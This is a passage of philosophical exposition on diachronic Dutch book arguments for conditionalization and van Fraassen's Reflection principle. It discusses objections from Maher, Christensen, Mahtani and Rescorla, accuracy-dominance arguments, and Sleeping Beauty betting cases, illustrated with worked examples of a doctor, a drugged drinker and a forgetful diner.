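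Daniel Garber objected that, on Field's proposal, repeating the same experience could raise a credence arbitrarily close to 1. If each look at the butler's photograph multiplied the odds by 1.5, ten looks would raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.98, even though the last nine provide almost no new evidence. Someone using likelihood ratios can avoid this by giving the later looks a ratio close to 1, because the first look makes them predictable whether or not the hypothesis is true. But then the strength of an experience depends on what came before it. It also depends on background beliefs, since a cloth's looking reddish is weaker evidence that it is red if you think the lamp has a red bulb. Weisberg argues that Jeffrey's rule therefore can't both ignore the order of experiences and let their strength depend on background beliefs.

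### Choosing the partition

All these methods take the partition as given. With finitely many worlds, any change that doesn't raise a credence from zero is a Jeffrey shift on the partition that has each world as its own member. Conditional on a single world, every proposition is certainly true or certainly false, so rigidity holds automatically and the rule returns whatever new credences we put in. Weisberg concludes that the rule is nearly vacuous without some constraint on its inputs.

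For example, the doctor who planned to ignore a positive test result follows Jeffrey's rule on the partition of her four worlds, but she can still be exploited by Lewis's bets because her plan violates the convex-hull condition. On the finest partition, that condition is the only one left. It limits her possible responses as a group but does not determine which experience should lead to which response.

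To be more informative than this, the rule needs a coarser partition and a reason to think that the experience leaves the credences conditional on each member unchanged. Diaconis and Zabell give an example with three trials, each of which can end in a 1 or a 0. If the observer regards the order of the results as irrelevant before and after some piece of news, the news can't change her credences about the order given the number of 1s. Given two 1s, for instance, each of the three possible orders has credence 1/3 throughout. She needs new credences only for the four possible totals, and Jeffrey's rule then determines her credences for all eight sequences.

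## Whether a foreseeable loss makes a plan irrational

Lewis's argument still needs the premise that a plan open to a sure loss is irrational. We can test this premise on the doctor. Her credence conditional on a positive result is 0.6, but she plans to adopt 0.4 if the result is positive, and she can foresee that she will lose 10 cents to the bookmaker either way.

### Refusing the first bets

Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, argues that an agent who sees the loss coming will refuse the first bets. Maher credits the point to Isaac Levi, who made it in 1987. In the doctor's case, the decision tree looks like this:

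- She buys the three morning tickets.
  - If the test is positive, she sells the bookmaker a ticket on infection for 40 cents and ends 10 cents down.
  - If the test is negative, there is no further trade and she ends 10 cents down.
- She refuses the morning tickets.
  - The bookmaker goes home, and she neither gains nor loses.

In the morning she thinks selling the afternoon ticket for 40 cents would be a mistake, because she values it at 60 cents if the test is positive. But she knows that by the afternoon she will think 40 cents is fair. Buying the morning tickets is therefore worth minus 10 cents to her and refusing them is worth nothing, so she refuses.

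Maher compares the later sale to a tax. Someone with credence 1/2 in rain may turn down an even-money bet on it if she has to pay tax on her winnings and can't deduct her losses. Her credence in rain is still 1/2, but after tax the bet is no longer at even odds.

The bookmaker might try to tempt the doctor by leaving her unsure whether he will return. Suppose he pays her a premium of 2 cents on every trade. The morning tickets are then worth 6 cents more to her than they cost, and the later sale is worth minus 9 cents. She should buy the tickets if she thinks he is less than two-thirds likely to return after a positive result. Her loss is no longer certain, because she finishes 56 cents ahead if he stays away and the patient turns out to be infected. Maher sees nothing irrational in risking a loss for a possible gain.

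Skyrms replied in 1993 that Lewis's theorem is correct, since it concerns an agent who posts her prices and honours them. He also questioned Maher's assumption that the bookmaker will stop trading if she refuses the morning tickets. A bookmaker who shares her morning credences and conditionalizes will be glad to buy the afternoon ticket for 40 cents whether or not they traded in the morning, and the agent will want to sell it to him.

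So the second branch of the tree must include the afternoon. If the test is positive, the doctor sells the ticket, losing 60 cents if the patient is infected and gaining 40 if not. As before, the planned sale is worth minus 10 cents by her morning credences, so refusing the morning tickets is no better than buying them. With the 2-cent premiums, buying is worth minus 3 cents on average and refusing minus 9, so she will knowingly choose the sure loss.

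Maher is right that the *certainty* of the loss depends on the morning tickets. Without them, the doctor faces a gamble that she might win. But Skyrms's reply shows that her expected loss of 10 cents doesn't depend on them. In the morning, she would pay up to 10 cents to have the afternoon sale blocked, while a doctor who planned to adopt 0.6 would pay nothing. So even without the tickets, she expects, by her own present credences, that her plan will lose her money.

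An expected loss of this kind doesn't require a bookmaker. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, describe Peter Brown's 1976 argument that planning to conditionalize has at least as high an expected utility as any other plan, whatever decision the agent will face after the evidence arrives. Every other plan has a strictly lower expected utility than planning to conditionalize for at least one possible decision.

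Suppose the doctor must decide in the afternoon whether to give a treatment that does one unit of good if the patient is infected and one unit of harm if not. After a positive result, she will treat if her credence in infection is 0.6, but not if it is 0.4. Her morning credences imply a 50 per cent chance of a positive result, and an expected benefit of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2 units, from treating after one. Her plan would lead her not to treat in that case, so it loses 0.1 units of benefit on average.

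Maher accepts a similar result, that other things being equal, an agent never needs to violate conditionalization to maximize expected utility. Skyrms thought he, Levi and Maher largely agreed by then. He also accepted that Lewis's theorem doesn't show that people must have an updating rule, or that they should avoid every sure loss whatever they must give up to do so.

### Two people, or one person at two times

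David Christensen raised a different objection in "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs" (1991). He noted that two people who disagree can jointly suffer a sure loss without either being irrational, and asked why the same shouldn't hold for one person whose beliefs differ at two times.

Two married doctors might share a bank account and both see a patient's positive test result, yet have different credences that the patient is infected, one 0.6 and the other 0.4. A bookmaker sells the first a $1 ticket on infection for 60 cents and buys an identical ticket from the second for 40 cents. The payouts cancel, so the couple loses 20 cents whether or not the patient is infected. Rationality doesn't require spouses to have the same credences, even if perhaps they should talk more before they bet.

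Weisberg reports Christensen's point that no single state of opinion makes all four of Lewis's bets fair, and that the loss therefore gives no reason to think any one state of opinion is faulty. Maher finds this persuasive.

One reply to the comparison with the couple is that the doctor already has her *plan* in the morning. This is better than replying that the same person pays for all the bets, since the couple's account also pays for both of theirs. Skyrms notes that it is easy to become sceptical about Lewis's theorem if we leave out the plan and consider only her credences at two times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mismatch is part of her present system of beliefs, because her plan already specifies how confident she will be of infection after a positive result. Even so, 0.4 is not her *present* conditional credence, so the mismatch seems further from an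 ordinary inconsistency than a violation of the probability axioms is.

The reply works best if the doctor endorses her plan. In that case, she accepts 0.4 as the right response to a positive result at the same time as her credences support 0.6. But if she merely predicts that she will drop to 0.4, perhaps because she tends to distrust good tests when she is tired, she is in much the same position as a woman who knows that her husband will sell a ticket too cheaply. She can foresee the mistake and even budget for it without sharing the opinion that leads to it.

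Some philosophers, including Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss, think that all requirements of rationality concern a single time. On this view, known as time-slice rationality, a doctor whose credence is 0.4 in the afternoon is not irrational merely because she has departed from her morning credences. If 0.4 is irrational, that is because her afternoon evidence supports a different credence. Defenders of this view can still accept a requirement on plans, since the doctor has her plan and her conditional credence at the same time. But they would reject the further requirement that she carry out the plan later because she made it earlier.

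### Losing money and disagreeing with oneself

Even if the doctor's plan is bad, losing money seems to be a practical fault, while conditionalization is supposed to be a rule about what to believe. Practical considerations can also favour breaking the rule. Maher imagines a superior being who gives eternal bliss to everyone who is certain that pigs can fly, and a drug that produces this certainty. Taking the drug could be an excellent decision, although it provides no evidence about whether pigs can fly.

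In a less extreme example from Maher, you can bet on a coin toss, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong, so you would normally decline. But you think there is a 90 per cent chance that a man named Persi knows how the coin will land, and you know that if you talk to him, you will become certain of whatever he tells you. Conditionalizing on what he says would make you only 90 per cent confident. Still, if you talk to him and bet, you can expect to gain 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2, or 70 cents, and if you don't talk to him, you gain nothing.

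Maher concludes that it can be rational to violate conditionalization. One could reply that the decision to talk to Persi is rational but the certainty that follows is not. This reply assumes that we can criticize a belief without considering its practical value, and a sure loss of money doesn't obviously justify that kind of criticism.

Many defenders of Dutch book arguments therefore say that the bets only *reveal* a fault. Frank Ramsey said that if someone broke the laws of probability, his choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". In the horse race example, the agent values a bet on "Alder or Birch" at 50 cents when it comes as one ticket and at 60 cents when it comes as two. Brad Armendt calls this "divided-mind" inconsistency. The agent has the same fault even if she refuses all bets, or if a generous bookmaker swaps sides so that she wins.

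This reading fits Lewis's own description of the non-conditionalizer, but it has several difficulties. One is that a person can be open to a sure loss without valuing anything in two ways. Someone who hasn't heard that mathematicians have proved Fermat's Last Theorem may have credence 0.9 in it. If we require credence 1 in every necessary truth, she is open to a sure loss, but she may have only one opinion about the theorem and one price for a bet on it.

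Another difficulty is that credences alone don't determine what a bet is worth to someone. In later work, Christensen considered "simple agents" who value only money, and value every dollar equally. He argued that if such an agent's credences violate the probability axioms, they justify bets that are sure to lose, so the credences themselves are defective, both in that agent and in anyone else who has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the fault may lie in the combination of the agent's credences and preferences, in which case the same credences need not be defective in people with other preferences. Weisberg adds that treating two fair bets as fair together comes close to assuming the additivity axiom, which the argument is supposed to prove.

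The consistency reading is harder to apply to conditionalization than to the probability axioms, because the doctor has one price in the morning and only plans to have the other, while the person betting on horses has both conflicting prices at once. Christensen accepts the reading for the axioms but rejects it for bets made at different times. If we accept the reply about plans, and the doctor endorses her plan, the bets reveal a conflict in her attitudes that morning. But this conflict concerns what bets are worth, so someone who wants a purely epistemic argument needs another standard for judging plans.

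### Judging plans by accuracy

In *Justifying Conditionalization*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) prove that, under certain conditions, conditionalization is the only updating rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility. In the simplest version, epistemic utility is accuracy.

As before, we can penalize a credence by the square of its distance from the truth. After a positive result, a credence of 0.6 in infection has an expected penalty, by the doctor's earlier conditional credences, of

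0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

For a credence of 0.4, the expected penalty is

0.6 × 0.6² + 0.4 × 0.4² = 0.28.

Each result has a probability of 0.5. Both plans call for a credence of 0.2 after a negative result, and the expected penalty for that credence is 0.16.

| | Expected penalty if she plans 0.6 | Expected penalty if she plans 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| After a positive result | 0.24 | 0.28 |
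| After a negative result | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Before the result | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The deviant plan therefore costs her 0.02 in expected squared error on infection. If she never saw the result and stayed at 0.4, her expected penalty would be 0.24. By her own lights, then, the test could improve her score by 0.04, and her plan throws away half of that. In general, if r is her planned credence in H after learning E, the cost is

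P(E) × (P(H|E) − r)².

Greaves and Wallace's result depends on how credences are scored. If the penalty were the distance itself instead of its square, conditionalizing to a credence of 0.6 after a positive result would have an expected penalty of 0.48, while jumping to complete certainty of infection would have an expected penalty of only 0.4. The result requires a *strictly proper* score, such as squared error. Under such a score, if expected scores are calculated from a set of credences that obeys the probability axioms, that set has a better expected score than any other.

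The calculation also counts against some plans that the betting argument can't exclude on its own. The doctor who tosses a coin to choose between 0.4 and 0.8 after a positive result is safe from a sure loss if nobody can bet on the toss. But both figures have an expected penalty of 0.28 after a positive result, so her random plan also adds 0.02 to her overall expected penalty.

Pettigrew and Briggs point out some limits of this argument. A plan with low expected accuracy may be unwise without being inconsistent, just as buying a lottery ticket may be. Some decision theorists also think a rational person may care about risk as well as expected value. And the argument judges the plan by the doctor's morning credences, so we need a reason to give those credences authority.

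This last problem is more serious in the afternoon. Suppose the doctor has seen a positive result and adopted 0.4. By her new credences, staying at 0.4 has an expected penalty of 0.24 and moving to 0.6 has one of 0.28. The same kind of calculation that favored planning for 0.6 in the morning now favors staying at 0.4. The argument gives her a reason to make a different plan, but no reason to change her credence once she has followed the bad one.

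### A rival that is more accurate in every case

Pettigrew and Briggs argue without using the doctor's credences to judge her plan. They add the penalty for her morning credences to the penalty for the credences her plan gives her after the evidence is in. They prove that if her plan departs from conditionalization, some rival combination of morning credences and plan dominates hers, meaning that it has a lower total penalty in every possible world. The rival can always be one that conditionalizes.

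For simplicity, the doctor's total error can be measured as the sum of the squared errors of her four morning credences and her afternoon credence in infection. The rival plan changes her morning credences in "positive and infected" and "positive and not infected" from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.25 each, and her planned credence in infection after a positive result from 0.4 to 0.5, with everything else unchanged. The rival plan conditionalizes, because the new morning credence in infection given a positive result is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5.

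| | Her total penalty | The rival's total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, infected | 1.060 | 1.045 |
| Positive, not infected | 1.060 | 1.045 |
| Negative, infected | 1.740 | 1.735 |
| Negative, not infected | 0.540 | 0.535 |

The full theorem counts her credence in every proposition at both times. This changes the figures, but a dominating rival still exists. As in a Dutch book, she could have done better however things turned out, and she can work this out without knowing the test result.

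The rival in the table also has different *morning* credences. If she kept her own and only raised the planned credence to 0.6, she would do worse whenever the test was positive and the patient was not infected. So the argument counts against the combination without showing which part to change. Philosophers call a requirement on the combination wide-scope. Under a narrow-scope requirement, she would have to plan on 0.6, given her morning credences. Pettigrew and Briggs defend only the wide-scope version. They say that a flawed person who is stuck with one unreasonable attitude may have to choose between making her other attitudes consistent with it and making them reasonable.

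A time-slice theorist may object to adding up accuracy across different times. Pettigrew and Briggs reply that it is better to be more accurate over a lifetime, but concede they don't know how to settle the dispute with someone who cares only about accuracy at each moment. *All About Actual Accuracy Dominance* suggests a better answer, that the credences and the plan are both present attitudes, so the sum combines two kinds of attitude held at the same time. This is the same reply as the one to Christensen, and it too supports a requirement on plans but leaves open what the doctor should believe in the afternoon.

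Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found an error in the part of the theorem meant to show that conditionalizers are safe. Suppose a doctor has credence 0 in a positive test result. The equation that defines conditionalization then doesn't constrain her response to one, so she could plan to become certain that a positive test was negative and still count as conditionalizing. Some rival plan would never be less accurate than hers and would be more accurate in at least one case. Nielsen repairs the argument by requiring agents to plan to be certain of whatever they learn, even if they gave it credence 0 beforehand. The repair doesn't affect the doctor in our main example, who has credence 0.5 in each result.

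These arguments avoid David Lewis's assumptions about prices and the value of money, but they require other assumptions about how to measure accuracy and why it matters. *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* (Peter Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson 2024), for example, questions whether accuracy is the only thing of epistemic value. If it isn't, a plan that loses some accuracy might make up for it in another way.

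### The shared assumptions about learning

The accuracy arguments describe learning in almost the same way as Lewis's argument does. The possible pieces of evidence form a partition, the agent learns the true member and nothing more, and her plan gives a definite response to each member. Both Greaves and Wallace and Pettigrew and Briggs score a plan in a given world by the credences it prescribes in response to the member that is true there. If a clerk swaps two reports, the doctor will end up with different credences from the ones that are scored.

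Pettigrew (2020) extends the dominance argument to cases in which the agent may become certain of something false. Overlapping evidence remains a problem because Schoenfield's result implies that conditionalizing on what one learns may not be the plan with the best expected accuracy. Nielsen keeps the assumption that the possible evidence forms a partition, but admits that it is "not really philosophically defensible" and should eventually be dropped.

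## The Reflection principle and its counterexamples

Bas van Fraassen used bets like Lewis's to defend a principle about how people should treat their own future opinions. In "Belief and the Will" (1984) he called it Reflection. Let P stand for a person's present credences and P_new for the credences she will have at some later time. Reflection says that

P(A | P_new(A) = r) = r,

provided that she gives some positive credence to "P_new(A) = r". For example, on the supposition that she will be 80 per cent confident of rain tomorrow, she should be 80 per cent confident of rain now. Averaging over all the values of r gives the martingale condition.

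A doctor who is certain that she will conditionalize on a true test result obeys Reflection automatically. Her credence in infection will be 0.6 exactly when the test is positive, so supposing that it will be 0.6 amounts to supposing a positive result, and her current credence in infection given a positive result is already 0.6. If several results would each lead her to credence r, her current credence given that one of them occurs is an average of numbers that all equal r, so it is also r.

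This derivation doesn't apply to someone who suspects that she will misjudge her evidence or learn something false. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) therefore proposes a qualified principle, which, unlike van Fraassen's, applies only to people who are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence. Briggs also shows that people who are nearly certain of this should come close to obeying Reflection.

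### Van Fraassen's bets

Van Fraassen takes Lewis's bets and replaces E with "I will have credence r in A". Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* describes two people who lose the same amounts on these bets.

Fred, a science student, has credence 0.2 that his experiment will give result E, and credence 0.7 in his exciting hypothesis given E. He breaks conditionalization because, if he gets E, he will be carried away and adopt credence 0.9 in the hypothesis. Delia now has credence 0.7 that kebabs are healthy. She gives probability 0.2 to being drunk by 10 p.m. and having credence 0.9 that kebabs are healthy. She breaks Reflection because her present credence, on the supposition that this will happen, is still 0.7.

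In the table, H is Fred's hypothesis or Delia's claim about kebabs. The "condition" is "the result is E" for Fred and "my credence at 10 p.m. is 0.9" for Delia. The figures are in pence.

| | Condition true, H true | Condition true, H false | Condition false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side ticket, bought for 4p, that pays 20p if the condition is true | +16 | +16 | −4 |
| £1 ticket on H, sold for 70p, with a refund if the condition is false | −30 | +70 | off |
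| Later £1 ticket on H, bought for 90p if the condition is true | +10 | −90 | no sale |
| Net result | −4 | −4 | −4 |

If s is the person's present credence in A on the supposition that her later credence will be r, the guaranteed loss on a ticket with a stake of 1 is

|r − s| × P(P_new(A) = r).

Maher combines the first two bets into one to avoid assuming, at this step, that bets acceptable separately are also acceptable together.

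### A forgotten dinner and a drug

William Talbott objected in 1991 that people forget things. In Mahtani's version of his example, someone is eating meatballs for dinner and is certain of it. A year later he will have forgotten, and his credence that he ate meatballs that night will be 0.1. If he is sure tonight that this will happen, his certainty now violates Reflection, and a bookmaker can sell him a ticket that pays $1 if he ate meatballs for $1 tonight and buy it back next year for 10 cents.

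Christensen's example is a drug that makes people believe they can fly. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 0.5 probability that someone has put it in her drink, in which case she will have credence 0.99 tomorrow that she can fly. Her present credence that she can fly, conditional on her having credence 0.99 tomorrow, is 0.01. If anything, this seems too high, but Reflection requires it to be 0.99.

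Tonight the bookmaker buys from her, for 1 cent, a $1 ticket on her being able to fly, with a refund if her credence tomorrow is not 0.99. He also sells her, for 49 cents, a ticket that pays 98 cents if her credence tomorrow is 0.99. If the drug takes effect, he then sells her a $1 ticket on flying for 99 cents. The two tickets on flying cancel, but she bought one for 98 cents more than she sold the other. Her 49-cent profit on the credence ticket reduces her loss to 49 cents. If the drug doesn't take effect, she loses the 49 cents she paid for the credence ticket. The formula gives the same loss, 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49.

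She could avoid the loss by being almost certain tonight that she can fly if she has been drugged, but that would be absurd. So if a sure loss of this kind shows irrationality, she is irrational for distrusting a drug. If it doesn't, Lewis's bets need some further feature to show that the doctor or Fred is irrational.

Van Fraassen continued to accept Reflection. In 1984 he compared stating one's credence to making a promise, and held that people must stand behind their future judgments as they stand behind their commitments. Van Fraassen (1995) noted that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would affect his mind. He also offered a new argument that didn't use Dutch books. According to Rescorla, that argument derives Reflection from conditionalization. Rescorla endorses Weisberg's objection that it works only if the person is certain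 that she will conditionalize and that she will know her own credences. The woman with the drink is not certain that she will conditionalize.

Rejecting every book whose bets take place at different times, perhaps because Christensen compared a person open to such a book to a disagreeing couple, would not remove the problem, since bets made at a single time also raise it. Rescorla discusses a principle called Self-Respect, which replaces the later credence in Reflection with the present one. Jordan Howard Sobel defended it with essentially the same bets. Rescorla borrows a counterexample from Sherrilyn Roush, in which a witness to a crime thinks John did it but also has strong evidence that very confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Supposing that her credence in John's guilt is 0.95, she may reasonably think his guilt is less probable than that.

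### Hitchcock's bookmaker and Sleeping Beauty

Christopher Hitchcock's "Beauty and the Bets" (2004) relies on the condition that the bookmaker must not know more than the agent, and applies it to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. "Halfers" think her credence in heads should then be 1/2, and "thirders" think it should be 1/3.

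A thirder violates Reflection on Sunday, because her credence in heads is 1/2 and she knows that it will be 1/3 on Monday. A bookmaker could sell her a $1 ticket on heads for 50 cents on Sunday and buy it back on Monday for 33⅓ cents. But he would have to know that it was Monday, which she doesn't know. Suppose he goes through the experiment with her and loses his memory too, so he has to make the same offer at every waking. If the coin lands tails, he buys two losing tickets from her and she finishes 16⅔ cents ahead, so she no longer faces a sure loss.

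The same ignorant bookmaker can exploit a halfer. On Sunday he sells her, for 75 cents, a ticket that pays $1.50 on tails. At each waking he sells her a $1 ticket on heads for 50 cents. If the coin lands heads, she loses 75 cents on the first ticket and gains 50 on the second. If it lands tails, she gains 75 cents on the first ticket and then loses 50 twice. She loses 25 cents overall either way. Hitchcock concluded that the right answer is 1/3.

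Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb replied that Beauty's betting odds can differ from her credence here, because tails doubles the number of bets. A halfer who knows that she will bet twice if she loses and only once if she wins has reason to refuse even odds. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, find this criticism unconvincing, but they see other serious problems with Hitchcock's argument and offer a new Dutch book argument for 1/3 that they think avoids them.

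The result also depends on how Beauty makes decisions. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what one should expect given that one performs it, while causal decision theory considers only what the act brings about. If Beauty uses the evidential theory, she treats buying a ticket now as a sign that she buys one at every waking. An evidential halfer will pay at most 33⅓ cents for a $1 ticket on heads, because at that price a gain of 66⅔ cents on heads balances two losses of 33⅓ cents on tails. This limit protects her from Hitchcock's bets. An evidential thirder will pay at most 20 cents, which makes her exploitable in the other direction. Briggs's doctoral thesis, *Partial belief and expert testimony* (2009), uses Dutch books to argue that evidential decision theorists should favour the halfer's approach and causal decision theorists the thirder's.

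Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, argues that evidential decision theorists lose in a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument requires Beauty's choice to be evidence about what she does both when her information is exactly the same and when it is different but symmetric.

Hitchcock's condition thus excuses the thirder for violating Reflection, but it doesn't excuse the woman with the drink. Her bookmaker only needs to know what she will pay tomorrow, not whether she can fly or whether the drug is real. Even if he took the drug too and agreed that 99 cents was a fair price, he could still follow the instructions he had written the night before. Likewise, in the dinner example, he could forget what was on the plate and still buy back the ticket.

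### Briggs's suppositional test

Briggs distinguishes Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that reveal only self-doubt. As Mahtani explains Briggs's test, a set of bets is a Dutch book if it loses money in every possible world in which the agent's credences lead her to accept it. To reveal incoherence, the same bets must also lose in worlds where her credences are different. The only thing held fixed is that whatever the agent has learned is true in all the worlds considered.

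Suppose Delia stays sober and her credence at 10 p.m. is still 0.7. She has made only the first two bets in the table and has lost 4p. If she had made the same two bets but her credence had risen to 0.9 and kebabs were unhealthy, she would have gained 16p on the side ticket and 70p on the refundable one, for a profit of 86p. Now suppose she gets drunk and makes all three bets. If her credence has not risen and kebabs are healthy, she loses 4p on the side ticket and gains 10p on the last bet, for a profit of 6p. Her bets don't lose in every world, so they show only that she doubts herself.

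Fred learns the result of his experiment, so the test holds it fixed. If the result was E, his three bets lose 4p whether or not his hypothesis is true. If the result wasn't E, he has made only the first two bets and loses 4p on the side ticket. None of the tickets' payoffs depends on his credences, so supposing different credences doesn't change the totals. By this test, Fred is incoherent and Delia isn't.

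Mahtani objected in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* (2012) that the test misclassifies some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. Rescorla describes the kind of case Mahtani used. Suppose that at 10 p.m. Delia will also know exactly what her credence is. That knowledge is part of what she has learned, so the test holds it fixed. She then loses 4p in every world, and the test classes her as incoherent. But knowing what one thinks when drunk is no reason to trust it, so at the start of the evening she seems just as reasonable as before. Mahtani concluded that, without another way to separate the two kinds of book, we should reject all diachronic Dutch book arguments, including Lewis's.

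Briggs's result has some merit, however. In the version of the case where Delia learns her own credence, she violates conditionalization as well as Reflection. Her credence in H, conditional on her later credence in H being 0.9, was 0.7, yet when she learns that her credence is 0.9, she has a credence of 0.9 rather than 0.7. Something does go wrong during the evening, but it is a mistake to blame her for it at the start, when she has only predicted it.

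### Changing what the words mean

Mahtani later proposed her own test, modelled on logical consistency. The sentences "All pencils are fish" and "There is a pencil that is not a fish" are inconsistent because they can't both be true, whatever "pencil" and "fish" mean. Mahtani suggests that a set of bets likewise shows incoherence only if it would lose money however we reinterpreted its non-logical words.

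Violations of the probability axioms fail this test. Someone with credence 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all whales are mammals can lose 10p on a pair of £1 tickets, whatever "whales" means. But whether Delia loses depends on what "credence" means. Suppose it meant half of what it does, so that an ordinary credence of 0.9 counted as 0.45. If she gets drunk, the bookmaker still sees the number 0.9 beside "Kebabs are healthy" and sells her the last ticket. But "My credence at 10 p.m. is 0.9" is false in the new sense, so the refundable ticket is cancelled, and she makes 6p if kebabs are healthy.

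The test also avoids counting people as incoherent merely because they are unsure of their own credences. Mahtani's Charlotte has credence 0.75 that London is a capital city, but is only 80 per cent sure that this is her credence. She will sell for 80p a ticket that pays £1 if her credence is 0.75, and she will lose 20p. If we hold her credences fixed, as Mahtani thinks defenders of Dutch book arguments usually do, that loss is certain and Charlotte counts as incoherent. Under the test, "credence" can be reinterpreted so that the sentence "Charlotte's credence that London is a capital city is 0.75" is false. She then keeps the 80p, so the bet does not show that she is incoherent.

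Rescorla replies that people bet on propositions, not on uninterpreted sentences. If two people use "credence" in its ordinary sense when they make a bet, other meanings the word could have had don't affect who pays.

Mahtani argues that Fred's bets lose on every interpretation, because either "E" is false and both tickets on H are called off, or "E" is true and all three bets stand. But the last bet depends on whether Fred becomes *certain* of "E", and on some interpretations he will be certain of a false sentence. If his hypothesis is true on such an interpretation, he makes 6p, just as Delia does. A defender of Lewis could avoid this with Rescorla's version of the bets, in which the later ticket is also called off if E is false. Mahtani leaves open whether Lewis's argument succeeds.

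### Whether the bookmaker can read her mind

Rescorla's own explanation is that van Fraassen's bookmaker needs infallible knowledge of the agent's later credence. Suppose the drug takes effect but the bookmaker thinks it hasn't. He doesn't sell the 99-cent ticket. If the woman can't fly, she keeps the 1 cent he paid her and her 49-cent profit on the side ticket, finishing 50 cents ahead.

Van Fraassen could answer that she surely knows her own credences, and that the bookmaker may know whatever she knows. Rescorla denies that she must know them. A defence attorney may convince himself that he probably believes his client is innocent when he has a high credence that the client is guilty, and hardly anyone can tell a credence of exactly 0.99 from one very slightly lower. Lewis's bookmaker avoids the problem by working from the agent's plan.

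Rescorla supports this with the converse theorem for evidence that may be false, which shows that anyone who obeys the probability axioms and conditionalizes is safe from a Dutch book, even if she violates Reflection. The woman can conditionalize and still violate Reflection if we drop Lewis's assumption of factive learning. If she becomes certain that her credence in flying is 0.99 and conditionalizes on this, her credence in flying becomes 0.01. She is then certain of something false about herself, which Lewis's assumption excludes, and she will refuse the bookmaker's 99-cent ticket.

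Rescorla argues that even if the agent's introspection never fails, she can't be sure that it won't, so from her own point of view the loss isn't guaranteed. Rescorla grants that a Dutch book might support Reflection for someone to whom such a failure wasn't a possibility, but says that no such people exist.

This explanation has a gap. The bookmaker could make tonight's two bets depend on whether the woman pays 99 cents tomorrow for a $1 ticket on flying, instead of on her credence. He could then offer her that ticket whatever he believed about her state of mind. If she buys it, all three bets stand and she loses 49 cents in total. If she refuses, she loses the same amount on the side ticket. Nobody has to know her credence, provided that she acts on it and has an opinion tonight about what she will buy.

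Rescorla's theorem doesn't rule out these bets against her, because it covers people who conditionalize, and the drug would stop her from doing so. The theorem shows that violating Reflection isn't enough to expose someone to a sure loss. It doesn't address people who violate Reflection because they foresee failing to conditionalize, as in the standard counterexamples.

### The present credence or the change

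Pettigrew takes the target of a diachronic Dutch book to be the updating plan. On this view, the bets show that moving to 0.99 because of a drug is a bad way for the woman to change her mind, not that her present credence of 0.01 is at fault. Reflection is therefore mistaken, because it constrains her present credence when the fault lies in the later change.

The convex-hull condition, which Pettigrew treats as a more general reflection principle, fits this diagnosis. If the woman isn't drugged, her credences tomorrow will be the same as tonight's, so tonight's are a weighted average of her possible later credences, with all the weight on the undrugged state. If nobody can bet on what she will believe or do tomorrow, she is therefore safe from a sure loss, although she still violates Reflection. But if she were certain to be drugged, a bookmaker could guarantee her a loss without any bets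 about her credences, by buying a ticket on flying from her for 1 cent and selling it back for 99. That loss clearly comes from the change in her credences itself. Rescorla says that reasoning like his would defend even someone who is certain of her future credence, but doesn't give the argument.

But she only predicts that she might believe she can fly; she doesn't plan to believe it. If the argument applies only to plans that people endorse, it doesn't apply to her, or to the tired doctor who merely foresees her own mistake. If it also applies to dispositions, it implies that anyone whose mind a drug could affect is irrational, but being susceptible to a drug is hardly irrational.

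Simon Huttegger gives Reflection a weaker role, as an ideal of consistency between present and anticipated opinions. On this reading, the 49-cent loss shows that the woman's two states are inconsistent, but not that she is irrational. The ideal explains why Reflection seems right for someone who expects only to learn, and why someone who expects to be drugged should depart from it. But if we read Lewis's bets the same way, they show only that a person who doesn't conditionalize falls short of an ideal, which is less than Lewis wanted to prove.

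Lewis could narrow his claim to accommodate the case of the forgotten dinner. The man's credence falls from 1 to 0.1, whereas conditionalizing never lowers a credence of 1. Mahtani notes that he still seems coherent, because he has lost evidence. She considers an amended rule that compares a person's new credences with his old conditional ones only if his total evidence is his old evidence plus what he has since learned. The man who has forgotten his dinner doesn't violate that rule, but Fred does, since he still has all his old evidence when he overreacts to the new result.

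## Changes of belief that were not planned

Lewis's bookmaker must know how the agent will respond to what she learns, but people often don't know this about themselves. The physicist who noticed that his measurements matched the digits of π had not considered that possibility beforehand, so he had no plan for it that he could have told a bookmaker.

### Agents without a rule

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), van Fraassen used a diachronic Dutch book to argue against inference to the best explanation, the practice of favouring whichever hypothesis would best explain the evidence. This practice is an "ampliative" rule for changing beliefs, a term that *The False Hopes of Traditional Epistemology* uses for any rule that goes beyond a purely logical assimilation of the evidence.

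Suppose the doctor always sets her credence in infection 0.1 above her conditional credence after a positive test, because infection explains a positive test so well. Her conditional credence is 0.6, so she plans to adopt 0.7, and Lewis's bets cost her 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 cents.

Suppose that she has no such rule. One afternoon she reads a positive result, the explanation happens to strike her as a good one, and she ends up at 0.7. Nobody could have known that morning that she would, so a bookmaker could not have guaranteed himself a profit, just as he could not against the doctor who tossed a coin. In a part of the book titled "Belief as Rational but Lawless", van Fraassen concluded that anyone who follows a rule for updating should follow conditionalization, but that a rational person need not follow a rule at all.

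Even if she has no plan, the bookmaker can still exploit her if everyone can see that she will overreact, because he only needs to know which side of 0.6 her degree of belief will end up on.

### Having a plan and keeping to it

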